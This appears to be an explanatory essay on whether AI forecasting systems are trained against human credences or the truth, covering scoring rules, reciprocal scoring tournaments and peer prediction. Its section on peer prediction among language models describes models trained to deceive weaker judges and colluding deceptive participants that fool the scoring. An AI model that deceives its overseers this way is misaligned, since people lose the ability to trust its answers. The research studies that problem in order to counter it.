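# Human credences or the truth as the target of an AI system's forecasts

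## The two targets and how they differ

An AI forecasting system assigns a probability to a claim, such as that a drug will win approval by June or that a law reduced unemployment. Its developers train and evaluate the system by comparing that probability with a quantity called the target. Choosing a target is easy for the drug claim, because everyone will know the answer in June. But many claims that matter to governments, companies and scientists are hard to verify, meaning that nobody can check them in time, at acceptable cost, or at all. For these, developers must decide whether to score forecasts against what people believe or against what is true.

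Suppose a city lowered its speed limit ten years ago, and an official now asks an AI system whether the lower limit has saved lives. The system gives a 70% probability that it has. Road deaths have fallen since, but cars have also become safer and ambulances faster, and nobody can observe how many people would have died under the old limit. The claim still has a truth value, 1 if the limit saved lives and 0 if it did not, and a developer who uses the truth target scores the forecast by its distance from that value. That value is hard to find out. A human credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, is much easier to get. A road-safety researcher who has read the studies might put hers at 0.85, and a developer who uses the credence target scores the 70% by its distance from that number.

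Honesty differs from both targets. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a truthful AI system, whose statements match the world, from an honest one, whose statements match its own beliefs. Under the credence target, the system's statements should match someone else's beliefs. If the system's own probability in the speed limit example is 0.7 and it expects the researcher to say 0.85, the credence target rewards it for answering 0.85.

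### Resolution, calibration and scoring

Forecasters call the event or ruling that settles a question its resolution. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 12 December 2023 on whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. It resolved as "yes" on 14 March 2024.

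The speed-limit claim has no such date. A city could appoint a panel of statisticians and treat their verdict as the resolution, but the panel could be wrong, and a forecaster who agreed with it would then score well despite being wrong too. The same difficulty arises in one of the schemes Evans and colleagues discuss for how institutions might police false statements by AI systems. Evaluators give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, which for a clear proposition represents the probability that it is true. On a question like the effect of minimum wages on unemployment, where informed people disagree without any of them making an obvious mistake, this score is hard to distinguish from the evaluators' own credence. (For such questions, they suggest that evaluators penalise only overconfident answers.) Some targets described as the truth are therefore the credences of carefully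 chosen people.

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims she puts at 70% are true, and likewise for every other probability. One can check this only over a collection of claims, and a forecaster can achieve it without much skill. If seven in ten speed-limit reductions save lives, someone who answers 70% for every city is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the cities where a reduction saves lives from those where it doesn't.

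A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and truth value. The rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her real credence, and strictly proper if she expects every other report to score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that this property encourages forecasters to make careful assessments and report them honestly. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where Glenn Brier in 1950 looked for a score that weather forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly.

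The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the truth value, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the claim is true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is false. A forecaster whose real credence is 0.7 therefore expects

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If she plays safe and reports 0.5, she also expects 0.25. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, she would expect 0.42 for reporting her actual credence of 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so she would do best to pretend to be certain.

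### The best forecast under each target

Write X for everything the AI system knows when it makes the forecast, T for the truth value, H for the person's credence and f for the forecast. Under the truth target the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(f − T)² | X] = (f − P(T = 1 | X))² + Var(T | X)

The second part is the variance of T. It does not contain f, so no forecast can reduce it. The first part is zero when f equals P(T = 1 | X) and positive everywhere else. The best forecast is therefore the probability that the claim is true, given what the system knows. The same algebra applies to the credence:

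E[(f − H)² | X] = (f − E[H | X])² + Var(H | X)

Here the best forecast is E[H | X], the credence that the system expects the person to have. Both results follow from a standard fact, restated in Waghmare and Ziegel's review, that the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional expectation of the quantity being forecast. That expectation is a probability of truth when the quantity is always 0 or 1, and an average belief when the quantity is a credence.

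Subtracting one best forecast from the other gives the gap between the targets:

E[H | X] − P(T = 1 | X) = E[H − T | X]

The right-hand side is the person's average error, so far as the system can predict it from X. When it is zero, the two targets call for the same forecast, and when it is not, they call for different ones. (The derivation takes for granted that announcing the forecast changes neither T nor H, which does not hold for every forecast.)

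Errors in the researcher's credences that the system cannot predict from X average out. If she is sometimes 0.1 too high and sometimes 0.1 too low, and nothing in X indicates which, a system trained on her credences still learns the right probabilities. But if she regularly overrates speed limits because she has spent her career campaigning for them, the system can learn that bias. It will then answer 0.85 where the evidence supports 0.7, and this will count as good forecasting under the credence target.

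The two targets can differ even when the person is unbiased. Suppose a hundred cities lowered their limits and this saved lives in seventy of them. A careful researcher with no data on individual cities gives every city 0.7 and is perfectly calibrated. The AI system has the hospital records and can work out from them which seventy cities they were. Under the truth target it should answer close to 1 for those seventy and close to 0 for the other thirty. Under the credence target it should answer 0.7 for every city, which earns a perfect score of zero. The researcher's average error is zero over the whole list, but given the hospital records it is −0.3 in the seventy cities and +0.7 in the other thirty. The credence target gives the system no reason to use those records. The loss grows with the system's information advantage over its users, so it matters most for the systems whose forecasts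 people would most want.

Economists and computer scientists found the same condition when studying how to reward human forecasters when nobody can observe the answer. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes rules that score a forecast against a stand-in for the truth, a number between 0 and 1 that the organisers build from other people's forecasts. For such scores to reflect accuracy, the stand-in must be unbiased. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) consider a biased stand-in that is always 0 or 1. They prove that a corrected score can still rank forecasts in the same order as scoring them against the truth would, provided the organisers know how often the stand-in is 0 when the truth is 1, and how often it is 1 when the truth is 0. Those error rates are missing for hard-to-verify claims, because estimating them directly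 requires similar claims with known answers.

### What credences offer as labels

A developer who accepts all this may still prefer to train on credences, because a single truth value gives very little information about how likely an event was. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of a die roll, where the right forecast for a six is 1/6 but the label the model trains on is 0 or 1. Any single training step therefore rewards the model most for a confident guess that happened to be correct. The luck averages out over very many rolls. A credence of 0.17 from somebody who understands dice gives the model approximately the right forecast in one label, and it is available before anyone rolls.

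Credences therefore have some bias but much less noise than truth values, which are unbiased. Suppose that speed-limit reductions save lives in 70% of cases, and that a developer wants to estimate this frequency by averaging n labels from comparable cities. A truth label is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the average of n such labels has an expected squared error of 0.21/n. Suppose also that people's credences about these cities are too high by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of n credences then has an expected squared error of 0.1²/n + 0.05² = 0.01/n + 0.0025. The first term comes from the scatter and shrinks as labels accumulate, while the second comes from the bias and stays the same however many labels the developer collects.

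| Number of labels | Error with truth labels (0.21/n) | Error with credence labels (0.0025 + 0.01/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0035 |
| 80 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 |

Credences are the better target below 80 labels, and the truth is better above that. The crossing point is very sensitive to the bias because the calculation squares it. With a bias of 0.1, truth labels become better after only 20 cases, but with a bias of 0.01 this takes 2,000. The calculation also assumes that people's errors are independent. If they have all read the same misleading newspaper article, their shared error does not average out and counts as part of the bias.

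Lee and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind for prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts on future events and the price serves as a collective credence. They gave the simulated traders two sorts of error, one that all forecasters share and one that depends on who happens to take part. Market credences at the time of the question had the lowest variance and the highest bias, while outcomes had the highest variance and the lowest bias. The larger the market's bias, the fewer similar questions were needed for outcomes to become the better training target. They advise training on market credences when the data contain few similar questions and on outcomes when the data contain many. Even a very large dataset may contain few similar questions. American presidential elections, for example, happen only once every four years, and each has its own circumstances.

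The limited experimental evidence points the same way. *Learning with Confidence* (2024) reports a simulation in which graded labels gave more accurate estimates than 0/1 labels at every sample size. However, those labels were probabilities calculated for artificial data, and real people's credences would reflect their biases. Levy's test used a small language model and school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one condition, Levy rewarded the model for coming close to the answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage, drew a random yes or no with that probability, and rewarded closeness to the draw, so a problem whose answer was 40 got the label 100 in 40% of draws and 0 in the rest. The first condition ended at about 75% correct and the second, averaged over several runs, at about 65%. A model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format reached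 about 67.5%, so after 512 examples, training on the random outcomes had on average given no improvement over rewarding format alone.

Levy then moved to real events. Models trained on prices from Polymarket, a large prediction market, improved a great deal, and their forecasts came closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. Models trained on actual outcomes gradually came to answer 50% to every question. These results support credences less than they appear to, because Levy measured the first group's success by its agreement with market prices, the same target it had trained on. They therefore leave open whether those models had become better at predicting events. The models trained on outcomes also worked with different questions and a different source of information. In a note of October 2026, Levy adds that the training method included a step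 since found to harm calibration, which weakens the outcome-based results.

Training on outcomes may also harm a model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on them for long enough may push its forecasts towards 0% and 100%, a likely sign that it has stopped searching and reasoning properly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model for a single realised outcome can teach it to produce explanations that fit what happened instead of beliefs that the evidence supported at the time. Market prices are also flawed labels, according to the survey, because thin trading distorts them, traders copy one another, and participants make mistakes. Lee and colleagues add that a model trained only on market credences will find it difficult to surpass the market.

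Some developers mix the two targets. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a model that forecasts whether company mergers will go through. The model's labels blend the outcome with the probability that the market implied a week after the forecast date. The market's weight is 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls smoothly to zero as the deal nears resolution. Such a blend contains a little of the market's bias early on, when the outcome is noisiest as a label, and loses it later.

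### When no truth label exists

All of these comparisons need some truth labels, which sometimes come late. *Replication Markets* (2020) reports on a project that asked forecasters which published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. The results took a year even for the articles that the organisers selected for repetition, so in the meantime they tested a way of scoring forecasters against a substitute for the results, drawn from everyone's predictions.

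For other claims, the truth labels arrive too late to be useful. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that for forecasts more than a year ahead, developers will have no true answers to train on and will have to rely on human feedback. The table's column for truth labels is then empty, so human credences become the target by default. The essay suggests using questions that resolve within one to twelve months to learn which kinds of argument and which ways of working with an AI system tend to lead people to accurate forecasts, and then applying those lessons to the long-range questions. The lessons may not carry over. Reasoning that works for next spring's inflation figures may fail for the state of the world in 2050, and people will already have acted on the forecasts by the time anyone finds out.

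*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* considers several definitions of truth that an AI system might be trained on, including predictive power over future observations and surviving attempts at falsification. It finds all of them hard to turn into a practical training signal. Mathematics is an exception, but the essay focuses on fields such as philosophy, where proofs settle little.

A developer has to fall back on human credences when there are no truth labels, which is also where relying on them is least comfortable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues define fuzzy tasks in AI safety research as tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A systematic flaw is a bias in the sense of the calculation above, like the 0.0025 that no number of extra labels removes. We could state the size of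 the bias in the speed-limit example, but on a fuzzy task a developer has no truth labels to measure it with, and so cannot tell whether people are off by 0.01 or by 0.4.

### Three versions of the credence target

So far "the person's credence" has meant what the person believes now. This version is the easiest to collect but the least useful to the person. A system that perfectly predicts the official's present credence about the speed limit tells her something she already knows, so she has no reason to defer to it by adopting its number in place of her own. The formal conditions for deference require much more than accurate prediction of this kind. Predicting an expert's present credence is more useful to her, but its usefulness is limited by what the expert knows.

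In the second version, the target is what the person will believe later. If the person has spent the interval on evidence, argument or discussion, the result is a deliberated credence. Lee and colleagues use the SpaceX question to explain why later credences can make better labels. The question is asked in December and resolved in March, with an early test in February. Suppose the launch succeeds with probability 0.9 if the test goes well and 0.3 if it goes badly, and the test goes well two times in three. The right forecast in December is then (2/3) × 0.9 + (1/3) × 0.3 = 0.7. If the forecasters are too optimistic and expect the test to go well five times in six, their December credence is (5/6) × 0.9 + (1/6) × 0.3 = 0.8, which is too high by 0.1. By late February they know the test result, so their misjudgement of it no longer matters. Their credence is now 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the result,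 and averages 0.7 over many such cases. Each later credence is noisier than a December credence but much less noisy than the outcome. Its variance is 0.08 if the forecasters agree among themselves, compared with 0.21 for the outcome. In their simulation, Lee and colleagues find that with a moderate number of cases the intermediate credence can be a better label than either the December credence or the outcome.

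People will also have later credences on questions that never resolve cleanly. One of their examples is whether ChatGPT has had a positive effect on English education. No ruling will settle that, but people will know more about it in five years, and a developer can score a present forecast against their later view. Evans and colleagues propose something similar for everyday use. A person who suspects that an AI system has left something out could ask it whether she would significantly change her mind after a day of independent research. In most cases nobody will do the research, but an auditor could do it for a sample of answers and see how often the system was right.

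In the third version, the target is what the person would believe after ideal reflection, with unlimited time, all the relevant evidence and no mistakes in reasoning. No developer can collect this credence as a label. It is a hypothetical quantity, and a later credence can at most approximate it. In theory it has an attractive property. Write H* for the ideal credence, and suppose that the reflecting person has all of the system's information X among her evidence and draws the right conclusions from the whole. Then H* is the probability of the claim given a larger body of evidence that includes X, and averaging over the evidence that the system lacks gives

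E[H* | X] = P(T = 1 | X).

The system's best forecast of the ideal credence, H*, is the same number as its best forecast of the truth. H* may well end up at 0.95 or 0.1, but the system cannot predict which way it will move.

Both assumptions are necessary. A researcher who reflects flawlessly for a century but never sees the hospital records will still give each of the hundred cities 0.7. A researcher who sees the records but keeps misreading them in the same way will still make an error that the system can predict. Real deliberation lasts an afternoon or a few months, and it can introduce new mistakes along with new evidence. How far a deliberated credence can replace the truth value therefore depends on how much predictable error the deliberation removes.

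## Forecasters scored against other forecasters

Organisers of forecasting tournaments had to choose between the two targets long before AI developers did. An organiser who asks whether a mask mandate would save lives, or how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, has no resolution to score forecasts against, and so no obvious way to reward careful work. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed using human credences as the target for such questions. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into groups that do not communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. This lets the organiser calculate scores as soon as the forecasts are in.

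The organiser could ask how many people will die if the government mandates masks and how many if it does not, and ordinary scoring would work for whichever question resolves. But the difference between the two forecasts would not show the mandate's effect, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be severe, with 400,000 deaths, or mild, with 200,000, and that a mandate prevents a tenth of the deaths. If the government imposes one in 80% of severe epidemics and 20% of mild ones, the right forecast is 324,000 deaths with a mandate and 240,000 without, although the mandate saves lives in both cases. Karger and colleagues therefore ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. The answer would show the policy's effect, but ordinary scoring cannot be used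 because the question never resolves.

### Earlier methods

Economists had already studied games in which people profit by guessing one another's opinions. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared investors to entrants in a newspaper contest who win by picking the faces that other entrants find prettiest. Peer prediction, a family of methods dating from 2005, uses such games to elicit honest answers by rewarding people according to how well their reports predict someone else's.

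Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) is closely related. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric average of its predicted shares. If 30% of road-safety researchers say that a speed limit saved lives, and the group's average prediction was 20%, that answer earns log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41. An answer that is rarer than predicted loses points. Someone who believes that the limit saved lives will take her own belief as a sign that others share it. She therefore expects the answer to be more common than people predict, and she does best by giving it. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The argument for honest answers requires respondents to have the same prior beliefs about how common each opinion is.

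Reciprocal scoring is simpler because each forecaster submits only one number. It depends instead on whose forecasts are chosen as the target.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can submit 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They cannot see one another's forecasts. They win a large prize if all three numbers match and nothing otherwise.

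If Anna and Bob submit 0, Charlie wins by submitting 0 and loses with any other number, so he has no reason to do the modelling. The same reasoning applies if the other two submit 100 million or 500 million. All three outcomes are equilibria, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own forecast. The organiser wants everyone to submit 500 million but cannot tell them to, because that is the number she is trying to find out.

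Karger and colleagues add assumptions to rule out the two outcomes in which people put in less effort. They assume that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does but not necessarily who, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume everyone believes that all those who work hard will arrive at the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by submitting 500 million, and Karger and colleagues conclude that this is the only equilibrium left.

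The conclusion needs one more assumption, that Bob and Charlie trust each other to make the effort. If Charlie submits 0, the three numbers cannot match, whatever Bob submits, so Bob may as well skip the modelling. Charlie can reason the same way about Bob. Both of them skipping it is therefore an equilibrium, even though nobody wins anything. Such trust matters more in the tournament Karger and colleagues actually ran, because they compared each forecaster with the other team's median. If Anna submits 500 million and her eleven teammates submit 0, her team's median is 0, so most of a team has to be conscientious and the other team has to expect this.

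They also give a more general model, in which a forecaster chooses an effort e and a forecast f to maximise

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here θ is the right answer, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of her effort, which buys her a more precise estimate of θ. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to submit:

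f = (α E[θ] + π E[f̄]) / (α + π)

If she considers the others unbiased and has only her own estimate to go on, both expectations equal that estimate, and she submits it. But if π is three times α, and she expects 300,000 deaths while thinking the others will average 260,000, she will submit 270,000. A larger prize makes her work harder, but it also moves her forecast closer to the average she expects from them.

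### Testing the method on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues first tried reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would resolve on 30 June 2021, less than four weeks after the survey. The quantities to be forecast included new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Central Park and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each, participants gave a median estimate and four other percentiles. The researchers recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who answered inattentively, too quickly or inconsistently.

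The researchers assigned these people at random to three groups. One competed for $100 prizes by coming close to the actual outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes by coming close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, people who had performed in the top 2% across several forecasting tournaments. In the control group, the prizes went to randomly drawn participants. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better. (The control group's own median is below zero because a few very inaccurate people raise its average.)

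| Group | Participants | Error of the median estimates | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Karger and colleagues chose in advance to judge accuracy mainly by the median estimates. On that measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40) and better than no scoring (p = 0.001). It did somewhat worse than scoring on outcomes (p = 0.03) on a second measure, which adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of five percentiles. This second measure is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster would do best by giving her best single guess five times. The typical range between the 5th and 95th percentiles was at least as wide in the reciprocal group as in the outcome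 group on all ten questions, so part of the gap may reflect wider ranges rather than worse knowledge.

A more serious limitation is that the reciprocal group was predicting superforecasters who were themselves competing to match the actual outcomes. When two groups predict each other on a question that never resolves, neither group is predicting people who are competing to match an actual outcome.

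### Thirteen pandemic policies

In the second study, two groups did predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters. Over two weeks, the forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 as things stood, and how many would die under each of 13 policies, two of which were bundles. They worked alone for the first four days and then discussed the questions within their teams. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between her forecasts and the other team's medians.

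The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order came first, with a median estimate of 48,000 lives saved in 2020. The stay-at-home order alone came next at 27,500. The forecasters estimated that a federal mask mandate would save 20,750 lives that year and that a $20 billion vaccine prize would save none.

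Karger and colleagues later compared this ranking with published research on similar policies. A study of 114 European regions found that restrictions on gatherings of more than 30 people were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 second from the bottom. The same study suggested that stricter mask rules did more than closing schools and universities, which fits the ranking. Other analyses found little evidence that contact tracing reduced deaths, and the forecasters had ranked it low too. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, the single policy the forecasters had ranked highest. Karger and colleagues reply that the order they described was stricter than most American ones. These checks are loose, because the policies differed in their details and the researchers chose the comparisons afterwards.

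The actual death toll is a stricter test. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the forecasters typically gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The country had reported almost 317,000 by 29 September. The forecasters may still have ranked the policies correctly, since an error that affects every policy alike can leave the ranking unchanged. But they were far too optimistic about the pandemic despite agreeing with each other. Both teams had read published epidemiological models and the news, so their forecasts could agree closely even if those sources were wrong.

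### Bias, private information and low effort

A forecaster who is scored against another group's forecasts, and thinks that group is biased, can score better by copying the bias than by correcting it. Karger and colleagues reply that this is no longer a good strategy when the other group has excellent track records, because there is no reason to expect its members to be biased. Their reply holds only for topics that the track records cover. In an anonymous survey of 19 participants after the policy tournament, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. Four participants gave suspected bias in the other group as a reason.

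Private information raises a similar problem. A forecaster who has read a relevant article in a language that few people know should ignore it if she thinks the other team has not seen it. In reply, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In a team of twelve, the size they used, it is 28%. The chances may not be independent, because people recruited in the same way tend to read the same languages. Even if one person finds the article, she must persuade her teammates before their median moves. Large teams help little when an AI system can work out from hospital records what no human panellist knows, because the chance of a panellist finding the information is then close to zero.

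Karger and colleagues suggest discouraging low effort by recruiting people who value their reputations, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to the team's discussions, and having outside judges rate the explanations. They would prevent collusion between friends on different teams by keeping membership anonymous or adding more teams. In the survey, the most common reason for departing from one's beliefs, given by seven participants, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

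### Carrying the result over to unresolvable questions

Reciprocal scoring, like any credence target, gives forecasters no reason to correct the errors of the people they are scored against. The first study shows that forecasters who aim at a good panel can do about as well as those who aim at the truth, but its questions were about the following month, so it cannot show that the panel would be accurate about the following century.

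Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that reciprocal scoring is only a "silver standard" and that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They propose pairing each question that will eventually resolve with a reciprocal one and measuring how the link between the two changes as the questions extend further into the future. They expect the link to weaken, but nobody yet knows how fast.

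Other researchers use agreement with peers in more limited ways. *WOMAC* (2025) describes a way to score forecasting competitions after they resolve. The method fits a combination of everyone's forecasts to the outcomes, then scores each forecaster against that combination, which reduces the role of luck. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* uses similarity to peers to identify talented forecasters before any question resolves. A tournament on existential risk used reciprocal scores for much the same purpose.

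### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. For questions about years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Asking for both removes the temptation to shift one's own forecast towards the panel's. But the reciprocal score then no longer rewards that forecast directly, and instead gives some evidence of whose forecasts to trust.

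Hadshar and the institute compared all participants with the 20% of each group that had the best reciprocal scores. The figures in the table are median probabilities. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
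| All AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

So the people who best predicted others' views saw less risk. If people who are good at predicting others are also accurate about the distant future, this is a reason to believe the lower numbers. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their scores may reflect how well they already knew each other's views. The best fifth of the experts also contains only five people. The two panels' medians for extinction differ by a factor of eight, and reciprocal scoring does not settle which panel should serve as the target.

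The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that have since resolved. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with her views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. If the organisers had scored this question against the superforecasters' median, a participant who saw the result coming would have scored best by answering 2.3%. However, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. A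 panel's median is therefore a much better target than one person's credence, even though it keeps the errors that most of the panel shares.

### Peer prediction among language models

A developer who trains a language model on questions that she cannot check often lets a second model judge the answers. A strong model can learn to deceive a weaker judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replace the judge's verdict with peer prediction. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

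log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

If reading the second participant's answer raises the expert's probability for the first participant's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the second participant scores log 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If the probability falls to 0.1 instead, the score is −0.69. The participants take turns in both roles, and nobody needs to know the correct answer. The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help the expert predict what others will say about it, including their mistakes.

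Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs about one another's answers, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. They acknowledge that models trained on different data will not share a prior. A second theorem lets the priors vary, provided they all come from the same population and there are enough participants and experts. If a question has four possible answers, both of the theorem's measures of variation are set to 1, and a participant can gain at most 0.1 by lying, 95% confidence requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover the main training experiment, which had four participants and one expert.

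In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. A judge fifty times the expert's size worked less well. In further tests, judges did worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked on models more than a hundred times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who cannot solve the case alone has to rely on the informant, so the informant's honesty matters more. The advantage disappears when the expert is strong. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correct answers was −0.16, compared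 with 0.24 for a judge of the same size.

The method also depends on how honest and accurate the peers are. The theorems cover a participant who lies alone, but not several who lie together. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or three of the four participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert still scored honest answers higher when two of the four were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were. Honest participants can also share a mistake they learned from similar training data. A model that repeats the mistake then helps the expert predict the others' answers, and so receives a good score.

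Results also varied by subject. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. Those are also the subjects where developers can most often check answers by other means.

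## Predicting what a person will conclude after more time

A careful fact-checker may need five hours to establish whether a politician's statement is true, so a thousand statements would take her about two and a half years. If she checks only fifty, an AI system can learn from them how her investigations tend to end and predict her conclusions on the other 950 within seconds. The system's target is the credence that one person would reach with more time, whereas reciprocal scoring used the median of a panel. One research group tried this with machine learning in 2018, and another with human forecasters in 2019.

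### Quick guesses as a guide to slow judgements

Fifty examples are too few for most machine learning methods. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposes adding quick guesses to the training data, since they take far less time to collect. A doctor's opinion after 30 seconds is some guide to her opinion after a full examination, and on very easy or very hard questions the two will often be the same. A system that learns when quick guesses match slower judgments could train mostly on quick guesses.

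The researchers also had a longer-term aim in AI safety. A system that made thousands of judgements a second, each matching the one a person would make after careful thought, might exceed human abilities yet remain understandable to people. Evans's slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, compare such a system with the Go program AlphaGo, in which a neural network learned to imitate the results of a slow search through possible moves.

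The researchers wrote 2,379 Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates (for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles). They also took 1,769 statements by American politicians and journalists from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Volunteers gave the probability that each claim was true. On a Fermi question, they had 15 seconds for a quick answer, 60 more to revise it, and then another 180. On a political statement, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and could search the web. The volunteers made 18,577 judgements on Fermi questions and 7,974 on political statements, about a third of them slow.

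Evans and colleagues tested how well several algorithms could predict the judgements of the volunteers, who were themselves trying to match the truth. The algorithms included the kind that recommends films by comparing viewers' ratings. The researchers also simulated a shortage of slow judgements by keeping them in the training data for only 3% of person-question pairs. The table gives the mean squared difference between each method's predictions and slow judgements held back for testing.

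| Method | Political statements | Fermi questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best algorithm, all slow judgements in training | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best algorithm, 3% of slow judgements in training | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Predict the truth with certainty | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Predict the average credence for true or false claims | 0.112 | 0.111 |

With 3% of the slow judgements, the best algorithms kept about two thirds of their advantage over always predicting 50%. This supports the idea that a few slow judgements can provide much of the benefit of many, although the advantage was small to begin with, especially on political statements. The algorithms could also learn from other people's answers to the same questions. One of the two most successful ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person and used only how everybody's answers to that question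 changed over time, so it could not make use of a question that nobody had answered.

Predicting the truth with certainty did worse than predicting 50%, because the volunteers were seldom certain. If a volunteer gives credence y to the right answer, predicting the truth has an error of (1 − y)² and predicting 50% has an error of (y − 0.5)². The first error exceeds the second by 0.75 − y, so the table implies that y averaged about 0.65 on political statements and 0.67 on Fermi questions. Even a system with every right answer would have to report numbers like these to score well, as the last row shows.

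The error from predicting the truth is also the volunteers' Brier score, since both are the squared distance between their credences and the truth. On political statements it was 0.242. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the volunteers were barely more accurate than that after up to eight minutes of research. An algorithm that predicted their credences perfectly would have had the same score against the truth.

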